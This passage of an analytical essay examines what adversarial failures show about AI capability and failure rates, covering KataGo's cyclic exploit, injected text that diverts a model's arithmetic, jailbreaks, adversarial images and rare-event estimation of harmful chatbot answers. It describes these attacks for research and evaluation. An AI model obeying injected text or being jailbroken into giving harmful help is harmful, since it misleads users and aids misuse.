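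Even when a system fails despite having the underlying competence, that competence may not be worth much to a user. Firestone was asking whether machines resemble human minds, whereas a driver needs the car to read stop signs correctly.

### Failing while not trying

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have built the distinction into a definition of capability for language models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The clause about trying excludes accidental successes. For example, if a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

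Here, a model is "trying" to add if adding explains its output better than any rival explanation does, which implies nothing about its intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a test in which the output should change when the evaluator changes the numbers and stay the same when the evaluator only rewords the question. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and measures how often the rest are correct.

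An adversary can stop a model from attempting the task. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a set-up in which a model has to ignore a marked block of text and answer a question such as 74 + 98. The attacker writes the text in the block and tries to make the model answer 42. If the attack works, changing 74 to 75 would presumably leave the answer at 42, so the model was not trying to add, and the evaluator discards the output. This seems right, since the 42 doesn't show that the model can't add.

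In a subtler attack in the same set-up, the attacker tries to get an answer that is one too high. The model answers 173, and if 74 is changed to 75 it answers 174, so it is plainly adding. Yet the test discards this output too, because deleting the attacker's text changes the answer to 172 but not the question. Read strictly, the test discards every failure that an irrelevant insertion produces, so no attack of this kind could count against a capability.

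Harding and Sharadin limit the test to changes the model could encounter in use, but this creates the opposite difficulty. If attackers can reach the model, those changes include inserted adversarial text. This text also changes the model's correct answers, so even its successes stop counting as attempts.

They present the test as one option among several and accept that it will sometimes be inadequate. They also warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they recommend reporting how often it tries when that matters. This advice is sensible when describing a model under attack. "It adds correctly when it tries, and the attacker stops it from trying half the time" is much more useful than "it can add".

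KataGo's defenders can't argue that the adversary diverted it from the game with irrelevant input, because every stone on the board is relevant. KataGo keeps choosing moves to win until it loses its ring of stones, so those games are failed attempts.

The account also explains why a jailbreak is informative. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries to fulfil them, and has little effect on its chance of success when it does try. A jailbreak gets the chatbot to try. They admit that a chatbot trained so well that no prompt could get it to try would be a hard case. It might still be true that the chatbot would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability.

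### Missed putts and masked abilities

Philosophers defined abilities in terms of trying long before anyone applied the idea to language models. In the simple version, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. J. L. Austin objected in 1956 with the example of a golfer who tries to hole a very short putt and misses, but could have holed it, since good golfers sometimes miss putts and nobody concludes from this that they can't putt.

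Circumstances can also block an ability without removing it. A gymnast who falls over while attempting a handstand on a rocking boat still knows how to do one. Philosophers call such an ability masked. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to content filters: if a perfect filter blocks all harmful answers, the model keeps its ability to produce them, but the product that combines model and filter lacks it. Anyone who claims that "the system cannot do this" therefore has to say whether they mean the model or the product.

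KataGo keeps losing to the same method, so its losses are unlike a good golfer's missed putts, which are scattered. A golfer who missed nearly every putt that curved to the left would have a narrower ability than people had thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an ability local if its owner can exercise it only in a narrow range of conditions. For example, a tennis player might be able to serve only when there is little wind and nothing to distract her. KataGo's ability is more local than its record suggested, though it held up in practically every game that people played against it before 2022.

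Some philosophers object to treating difficulty as something outside the ability. Mayr and Vetter argue in *Adaptive abilities* that most accounts look only at whether a person succeeds in certain possible situations, and neglect how people adapt as they exercise an ability. If adapting is part of the ability, a Go player who sticks to the same plan while an opponent slowly encircles a group of stones is showing a lack of skill, rather than a skill that something is masking.

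This view is convincing for Go, where playing well means coping with an opponent who wants to exploit your mistakes. It is much less convincing for image classification, because there normally isn't anyone optimising noise to stop you recognising a school bus. School algebra lies in between. Teachers deliberately put irrelevant details into word problems, so ignoring a remark about savings is arguably part of the skill, but they don't search for the remark most likely to confuse a particular pupil.

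Anyone who counts such failures should hold people to the same standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability. In a class of 14-year-olds, a few might well answer $4,625 to the store problem, although Rajeev and colleagues write that people solving the problems ignore the added sentences.

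## What one found failure says about how often a system fails

The fourth premise of the argument against capability claims was that it does not matter how anyone found a failure. That is true of worst-case claims, which a single genuine failure refutes, but not of claims about how often a system fails. If someone picks inputs because the system fails on them, that selection determines the failure rate, so the rate does not measure how often the system fails on other inputs.

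### Test sets made of errors

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, makes this point about language models. Researchers had begun to build test sets by having people write questions while a model answered them live, usually rewarding the writers for questions that the model got wrong. The finished test sets generally contained only those questions.

If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test set, and the model will score zero on it. Suppose two models each answer a million questions, and one gets 1,000 wrong and the other 300,000. If a tester builds a test set from 1,000 of each model's errors, each model scores zero on its own set, although one is wrong 300 times as often as the other. Models similar to the one whose errors were collected will also do badly on that set, whatever their ability. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless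 as measures of model capabilities".

A careful person would also score 0 percent on a test set chosen this way. Many questions about language have no clear-cut answer, so even a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority, and the test set would contain only those disagreements.

Bowman wants researchers to keep using such test sets because they help find the limits of a model and its training data. He also treats comparisons between models as a separate question. In one of his examples, researchers in 2017 wrote a program that altered reading-comprehension passages in ways that fooled software but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original passages and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 a newer system scored 89 and 69. A user can't learn from either altered-passage score how often to expect a wrong answer, but the rise from 39 to 69 is real progress. Some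 test-builders use weaker models than the one they want to test to select questions, which avoids forcing the score to zero. Bowman says this can still distort the score by any amount. He asks anyone who reports a failure to say whether the test was set up to trick that model or one like it.

His argument applies only in part to the Go program KataGo. The adversary plays new games and causes the losses itself, so its 97.3 percent win rate doesn't come from selecting KataGo's losses afterwards. That makes it a real failure rate, but only for games against one very unusual opponent. It doesn't show how often KataGo makes the same mistake against anyone else.

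### Ten million tries

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of ordinary inputs, and that a tester draws n of those inputs independently. The chance that the system gets through one try is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is very close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. The table shows the result for 10 million tries.

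| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 0.001 |

A reported failure gives some evidence about how often the system fails. A tester is about ten times as likely to find a failure if the rate is one in a million as if it is one in 100 million, so someone who thought those two rates equally likely should now favour the higher one by about ten to one. But the report barely helps to decide between one in a million and one in a thousand, because the tester was almost certain to find a failure at either rate.

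The tester could have settled that question by counting failures, since one rate produces about 10 and the other about 10,000, or by recording the number of tries before the first failure. "We found one" omits both numbers. For the same reason, a published attack success rate can rise simply because the attackers tried more often. Finding no failures is more informative. If 10 million independent tries produce none, the rate is unlikely to be above 3 in 10 million, since a higher rate would have produced a failure at least 95 percent of the time.

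Chatbots sample their answers, so the same model is more likely to fail at least once when it is tried more times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

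### Guided search is weaker evidence still

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and come from ordinary use. An automated adversary breaks both assumptions. Its chance of success depends on whether a failing input exists within its reach and how well it searches, and hardly at all on how often a user would produce that input.

A model might fail on exactly one string of 20 word fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^94 such strings, so nobody will ever type the failing one by chance. A search guided by the gradient might still find it in an afternoon, and the resulting report would look just like one about a failure that a thousand users meet every day. When random testing turns up a failure, a very low failure rate becomes improbable, but we can't conclude even that when guided search finds one.

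Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many fields a search can almost always reach a failure. In vehicle testing, for example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driver, human or machine, to avoid a crash. A search that can control the other car will find that crash, but finding it shows nothing about the driver.

A tester can avoid this problem by using the search only to suggest a weakness, then measuring how often that weakness causes errors on fresh inputs. Rajeev and colleagues did this when they counted the errors that their three all-purpose sentences caused, though their error rate applies only to maths problems with those sentences attached.

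### Why image attacks nearly always succeed

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared deliberate attacks on image classifiers with random noise. Their result explains why an attacker can expect to find a failure close to almost any picture. The networks they tested are now outdated, but the geometry holds for any classifier.

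Take a picture that the classifier labels correctly, and add Gaussian noise, which means shifting every pixel value by a random amount of typical size σ. Suppose the classifier gets a fraction μ of these noisy copies wrong. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the picture. Only movement straight towards the boundary can then cause an error, and the noise in any single direction is an ordinary bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ. For a fraction μ of the copies to cross the boundary, it has to lie at a distance of

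d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

The noise is much longer than that. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The noise added to each number contributes σ² on average to the squared length, so the typical length is σ√150,528, or about 388σ. Random noise of this length causes an error one time in a hundred, while an attacker who knows the right direction can cause one by moving the picture less than a hundredth as far.

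A much better classifier would hardly change this. If it got only one noisy copy in a billion wrong, the boundary would be 6σ away, and the noise would still be about 65 times as long as that distance. An attacker can expect to find a failing image nearby whether the error rate in noise is one in a hundred or one in a billion, so finding one helps to tell these rates apart only if we also measure how far away it is.

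Real boundaries are curved, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for boundaries of any shape. For any error rate μ below one half, it shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With a 1 percent error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. The theorem doesn't cover the distance from the original picture, so Ford and colleagues measured that by gradient search on several networks. For most pictures, the nearest error they found was about as far away as it would be with a flat boundary.

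The match is imperfect. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024. A network for handwritten digits was an exception in the other direction, because it resisted small deliberate changes but did no better than usual in noise.

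These results make a successful image attack less surprising, since any classifier that makes some errors in noise should also have failures close to the original image. They also count against Szegedy and colleagues' guess that adversarial images are extremely improbable. When Ford and colleagues plotted slices of the space of images, the error found by the attack and the error produced by random noise lay in the same connected region. The attack had found the nearest edge of a region that noise also hits at a measurable rate. How much this matters to users depends on how noisy their pictures are.

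### Rare failures at large scale

Someone who accepts all this may still reply that a rare failure is bad enough when enough people use the system. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day, and a one-in-100-million failure about 25 times.

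This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that rare failures never happen. A developer who tests a model on a few thousand prompts and sees no failures has learned nothing about rates this low. If each failure could do serious harm, 25 a day may be far too many.

However, the reply works only if the rate is known, and finding one failure doesn't establish it. If ordinary use would produce the failing input once in 10^30 messages, it would almost certainly never come up, even at a billion messages a day. A large user base is a reason to measure the rate, but it can't replace the measurement. An attacker who already knows the input can submit it on purpose, however rare it is in ordinary use.

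### Measuring rates for aircraft and cars

Engineers have long had to estimate the rates of failures too rare to observe just by waiting. They still search for failures, but they also keep track of how likely each one is.

Adaptive stress testing is the simplest of these methods. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. An adversary controls the random events in a simulated encounter, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. It gets a large reward if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. If they don't, it gets a penalty proportional to how far apart they stayed. At every step, the logarithm of the chosen event's probability is also added to its score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that end in a near-collision,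 the most likely one scores highest.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. Direct sampling with the same computing budget found none. In almost six million ordinary simulations of a later prototype, the near-collision rate was about 1.7 in 10,000, so reading the search's 18 percent as a failure rate would overstate how often the system fails by a factor of about a thousand.

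Many of the failures were far-fetched, even with the reward for likelihood. In some, a pilot flew the opposite way to the instruction before obeying it. The method ranks failures by likelihood but doesn't calculate an overall failure rate. It can still find faults that need fixing. In one set of three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft sent each other conflicting messages, and all three received the same instruction. The developers already knew of this very rare fault and were working on it.

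Stress testing can also compare two systems fairly if both face the same search. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, then put the same effort into looking for the reverse. They found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X was also safer in ordinary simulations, with 17 to 54 percent fewer near-collisions, depending on the set of encounters. This supports Bowman's view that comparing systems is a separate question from measuring their absolute scores.

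To get an actual rate, engineers use importance sampling. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied it to a self-driving car on a simulated motorway. Direct sampling needs roughly 1/(pε²) simulations to estimate a rate p with a relative error of ε. For a one-in-a-million event and a 10 percent error, that is 100 million simulations. Importance sampling draws its scenarios from a more dangerous distribution and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts as

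(probability of the scenario in ordinary traffic) / (probability of the scenario in the test)

and the estimate is the total of these weights divided by the number of simulations.

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on one ordinary trip in 10,000, and that the tester makes this happen in half of all simulations. Each simulated cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the self-driving car crashes in a fifth of the cut-ins and never otherwise, a tenth of the simulations end in a crash. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.0002, or one crash in 50,000 trips. This is correct even though the tester searched for crashes on purpose, because the weight corrects for how much more often cut-ins happen in the simulations than on ordinary trips.

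O'Kelly and colleagues found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events this way as with direct sampling. They stress that the rate is meaningful only if the tester can estimate what ordinary traffic is like. They built their traffic model from recordings of American motorways, and any error in that model carries over into the rate.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applies a related method to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester first estimates how often another car comes fairly close, then how often a fairly close car comes very close, and so on up to failure. If there are six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the failure has a probability of one in a million, but each step is easy to estimate. At every step, the program discards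 the safest simulations and makes varied copies of the rest.

Norden and colleagues estimated one failure in 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would have needed. OpenPilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles on real roads. At the simulated rate, that would mean about 8,000 failures, yet they note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The estimate depends on how realistic the simulation is, and the simulated traffic may have been harsher than real traffic. Drivers may also have stepped in, as they are supposed to with this kind of system.

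### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave over tens of thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred. A query that did not produce a harmful answer may still have had a small probability of producing one, which they call its elicitation probability. A test that records only whether each answer was harmful does not measure this probability.

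Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers extrapolated from those. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that when ψ is high and a fraction 1/n of queries score above it, log(1/n) is often close to a straight-line function of ψ. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger n.

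Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries typically scores −2, an elicitation probability of 0.06 percent, and the worst of 1,000 scores −1.5, or about 1.1 percent. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the worst of 10,000 should score −1, or 6.6 percent, and the worst of 100,000 should score −0.5, or about 19 percent. A developer who had seen no query above 2 percent would therefore have good reason to expect one near 20 percent among 100,000.

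To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions. They put the queries to Claude models of the time. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

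Their forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the worst query's probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in up to 500,000 would be the harmful one, and found that this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce it.

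A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a single found failure leaves a far wider one. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and forecasts for a popular chatbot would need to reach six or more. They also assumed that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, which is doubtful when attackers change their approach after each failed attempt. A model wrote the queries as attempts at misuse, so the forecasts apply to attackers of that kind, not to ordinary users. Jones and colleagues compare their method with optimising for a failure directly, which they note can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice and miss behaviour that does.

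Calculating the probability of one fixed answer is crude, since a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling instead. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

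They also had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to trick the target. One request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, had a less than one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. A rewording that asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently" had a 19 percent chance. So a failure that looks extremely rare may be common under a slightly different wording. One found failure is a poor estimate of how often a system fails, but it can be a useful starting point for measuring that rate.

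Liu and colleagues do without the unsafe version. Their program generates many answers at once with the original model and periodically predicts which unfinished answers are most likely to turn harmful. It makes extra copies of those and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the total the same. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however poor these predictions are, though poor predictions make it noisier.

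These tools become less reliable at still lower rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on very small language models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search through possible inputs often found no example of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. A method that recombines the network's internal activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an overestimate may be preferable for someone checking for catastrophic risks, but not for someone who wants to avoid false alarms.

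In principle, the same method could estimate how often KataGo makes its mistake with rings of stones in games against people. A tester would need a model of how people play, an adversary that steers games towards rings, and a record of how much less likely each of the adversary's moves would be in a human game. The 97.3 percent win rate includes no such correction, so on its own it is compatible with KataGo making the mistake in one human game in a thousand or one in ten million. KataGo's long record against people before 2022 is better evidence of the rate, and it suggests that the rate is low.

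## Whether a system that can be exploited is still superhuman

If KataGo seldom makes its mistake against people, it can keep a record that no human player could match. Whether that makes it superhuman depends on what the word means. A superhuman player could be one that beats the best people in ordinary play, one that doesn't lose to any person, however well that person has prepared, or one that never makes a blunder an ordinary person would avoid.

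### Three meanings, applied to KataGo

KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play. People have mostly used the word in this sense since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. People concluded that programs had overtaken humans despite the lost game, so this meaning leaves room for some failures. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a LessWrong forum post, David Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings of stones arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

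KataGo is not superhuman against prepared opponents, since Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic exploit and won nearly every game. But requiring a player to beat every prepared opponent would also disqualify every human champion, because champions sometimes lose to people who have studied them. A fairer test compares how often KataGo and the best human players lose to prepared opponents. KataGo still does badly on this test, because nobody expects a top professional to lose repeatedly to an amateur who has learned one trick.

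KataGo also makes blunders that people would avoid. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time". A grandmaster who overlooks a checkmate in one move, which a club player would see, has made the same kind of blunder, but KataGo makes its blunder whenever an opponent sets it up.

Wu's "superhuman on average" and Adam Gleave's "typically superhuman" refer to superiority in ordinary play, not to either of the two stronger meanings. Gleave told Scientific American that he had "definitely wrestled with" whether the word still made sense. The LessWrong post uses a stricter definition, under which a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it. Its author first wrote that Go was no longer "solved", but agreed to drop the phrase when readers objected that a game is solved when perfect play is known. One of those readers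 called KataGo "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

That last description is the most useful because it states the condition under which KataGo fails. "Typically" and "on average" are accurate, but they suggest that KataGo loses through occasional bad luck, when its losses depend on who its opponent is and what that opponent knows.

### Preparation, or a simulator of Magnus Carlsen

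A commenter on the post objected that a program had found the strategy, using a substantial share of the computing power that went into KataGo itself, and that people had only carried it out. The post's author replied that this was ordinary preparation. Before a game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, the author would study Carlsen's games with a computer and play any refutation it found of a favourite opening. If that won the game, the author argued, nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen, or give the win to a friend who had found the line or to the writer of an opening book that Carlsen hadn't read.

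In the reader's version of the example, you have a simulator of Carlsen and query it millions of times, on any positions you like, while training a program to beat it. If you then won using what the program had found, it would be "pretty borderline" whether you had beaten Carlsen.

The author answered that a player has to remember and apply whatever the program finds. Nobody can memorise every branch of a game, so the program has to supply something compact that works in many positions. If a human trainer supplied it, people would call it an insight or a tactic. But the author accepted that if the program discovered that two odd opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him at chess. The author also doubted that searching Carlsen's play would find anything a weak player could use, and expected that only another elite grandmaster could exploit his flaws.

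The author is right about who won the games, since Pelrine had to apply the method without help. But the reader's example raises a different problem, which the reply doesn't settle. People have prepared against Carlsen for years, but never by playing millions of games against a perfect copy of him. Perhaps the author is right that such a search would find nothing simple, but before 2022 most people would have said the same about KataGo.

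### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability, the measure of how far a fixed player falls short of perfect play against its worst opponent, makes no reference to people:

exploitability(π) = max over b of u(b, π) − v

Here π is the fixed player, b is an opponent, u(b, π) is the opponent's average score, and v is the score the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so that v = 0. Suppose Ann plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Her opponent has three simple options:

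- Always paper scores ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼.
- Always rock scores ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0.
- Always scissors scores ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −¼.

The best response to Ann is paper, so her exploitability is a quarter of a point per game. If Ben always plays paper, he beats Ann by a quarter of a point per game, but his exploitability is a full point because anyone who always plays scissors beats him every time. A player who picks each option a third of the time can't be exploited, but only breaks even with everyone, including Ann and Ben.

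A player can win a tournament and still be very easy to exploit, and a player that nobody can exploit may have an unremarkable record. KataGo has a superb record but is nearly as exploitable as a player can be.

### Poker programs that did worse than folding

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found the same gap in poker. They studied two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have. Before each hand, one player must put in a fixed sum called the big blind, and the other must put in half of it. A player who immediately folds every hand therefore loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand.

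The strongest poker programs of the time worked out a strategy for a simplified version of the game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, and then used that strategy in the full game. In each match between the top three programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winning margin was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Judged by those matches, the three were almost equally good.

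Lisý and Bowling built an opponent that knows how likely the program is to take each action with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It starts by treating all the pairs it can't rule out as equally likely, and updates these probabilities after every action. If the program always raises with two aces but raises with a particular weak hand only one time in ten, a raise makes the aces ten times as likely as that weak hand. The opponent then calculates what each of its options is worth, assuming that nobody will bet again. With 10 chips in the pot, 5 to call and a 40 percent chance of winning, a call is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 chip, which is better than folding.

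| Program | Loss to an opponent that only folds or calls | Loss to an opponent that may also bet, in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 (second in that year's competition) | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 (third) | 0.41 | 3.30 |

Losses are in big blinds per hand, and the last column gives the largest loss Lisý and Bowling found for each program. Allowing for chance, they conclude that each program can be exploited for more than 3.18 big blinds per hand. Each would have lost less than a quarter as much against its worst opponent by folding every hand. Act1 looks the hardest to exploit, but it had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

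These figures are minimums, because a cleverer opponent might win more. A weak result for an attacker is therefore poor evidence that a player is safe. When the opponent was free to bet from the first round, it bet too early and won only 0.62 big blinds per hand from Hyperborean 2013, instead of 5.06. It also lost to a fifth program, although a more thorough search could exploit that program under the same betting limits.

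The four programs were strong compared with other programs, but that doesn't make them superhuman. Real opponents also don't know a program's exact probabilities. By 2015, the program Cepheus played limit hold'em, a smaller form of the game with fixed bet sizes, so close to perfectly that Lisý and Bowling call that game essentially solved. Its strategy fills 11 terabytes and took more than 900 years of processor time to compute. No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in limit hold'em, so the same approach isn't feasible there or in Go.

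### Three replacements for the word

The definitions of robustness that Tseng and colleagues applied to Go programs could each partly replace the word "superhuman", because each specifies what to measure and the word alone does not.

The term "human-robust" precisely defines the demand for no avoidable blunders. Tseng and colleagues call a program that meets this demand "consistently superhuman". In their test, an all-knowing observer picks when the ordinary player takes over, because the player would otherwise have to foresee the program's mistakes or play better than it throughout. The player has to do better on purpose. Some beginners escape certain traps by accident because they waste moves capturing stones that are already lost, but this doesn't count because they would lose that protection as they improved.

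The phrase "ordinary skill" comes from patent law, and a tester can replace it with the skill of an amateur, a professional or a world champion. The tester also has to list the opponents, because without a list no program could pass. One can always imagine an opponent that resigns as soon as it detects that it is playing a person. Even with a list, the test is severe, since a world champion who overlooked a single mate in one move would fail it. Failing it therefore doesn't show that a player is worse than people overall.

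Training-compute robustness measures how much computing power it takes to train a winning adversary. A developer could claim that beating a program half the time takes at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the program, and a rival could refute the claim by doing it with less. Researchers can only lower the estimate, because they can't try every way of training an adversary. The measure also depends on access, since someone who has the weights can copy the program and win half the games without any training. It leaves out what happens after an exploit is published, when an amateur can learn it from a web page without training an adversary.

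The last definition, inference-compute robustness, is about how much extra search helps. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues gave each program more and more search against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. The programs needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat that copy, although the copy was much better at Go. None of the three meanings of "superhuman" covers this, but it matters to anyone who hopes a system will catch its own errors given more time.

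### Contradictions in a chess program

People can recognise KataGo's blunder because they know the right move, but in most positions they can't judge a superhuman program that way. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) avoid this problem by looking for pairs of judgements that can't both be right. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person, which rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

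One check swapped the two sides' pieces, which leaves the player to move with the same prospects. Another rotated or reflected boards without pawns, where direction makes no difference. Two others compared the rating before and after a move, using either the only legal move or the one Leela recommended. Tiny differences are normal, so the table counts only large ones.

| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
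|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero because White could force checkmate. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

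Fluri and colleagues also used an automated search that generated new positions from those on which Leela's evaluations had been most inconsistent. With Leela searching 1,600 positions per move, 0.05 percent of random boards produced a difference above 0.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 percent of boards from the automated search. The automated search found fewer small differences than random sampling, about 9 percent of boards compared with 15 percent, because it concentrated on severe ones.

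Leela sometimes gives equivalent boards very different ratings, and even a beginner can see that at least one of them must be badly wrong. This doesn't prove that the beginner would have done better, since they can't tell which rating is wrong and may have no idea what to play. A program can also misjudge its chances and still choose the best move. A grandmaster would probably also give inconsistent ratings if asked to rate a position and, a week later, its mirror image. The contradictions therefore show that Leela isn't perfectly consistent, but not that it makes blunders a person would avoid.

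### Whether people would do better

Showing that a system fails where people succeed requires giving people the same test. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) score quiz questions by comparing people with models. They estimate the chance that a skilled person answers a question correctly, subtract the chance that a skilled model does, and reduce the score if experts disagree about the question. They applied this score to four sets of questions meant to be hard for machines. On two of them, the models they tested had been ahead of people since 2022. Questions written to fool models may stop showing any human advantage within a few years.

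Researchers have also tested optimised attacks on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment Firestone cited, which used a model of the retina. The researchers altered pictures to fool ten image classifiers at once, then showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. A burst of random patterns followed each picture, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The changes were large enough to notice but too small to make someone with time to look mistake a cat for a dog.

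Any visible noise might cause mistakes in such a brief glimpse, so as a control the researchers turned the same alteration upside down and added it to the same picture. Among people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 of 35 were less accurate with the real attack than with the control, as were 16 of 24 who sorted spiders from snakes and 23 of 32 who sorted broccoli from cabbage. In a further test, neither answer on offer was correct. When shown an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the classifiers, people also chose "dog" more often than "cat".

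The effect was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and put the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The attacks fooled two held-out classifiers 57 to 89 percent of the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran a test with no time limit, in which people made errors on 13.5 percent of the attacked pictures of cats and dogs and 8.9 percent of the controls, though the alterations may have hidden details that people needed. In three larger experiments, each with about 390 people, viewers compared two nearly identical versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They picked the version that the classifiers favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, even though the changes were far fainter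 than before. This shows that people are sensitive to the alterations, but not that they mistook what was in the picture, because the question forced them to choose between two versions of the same thing.

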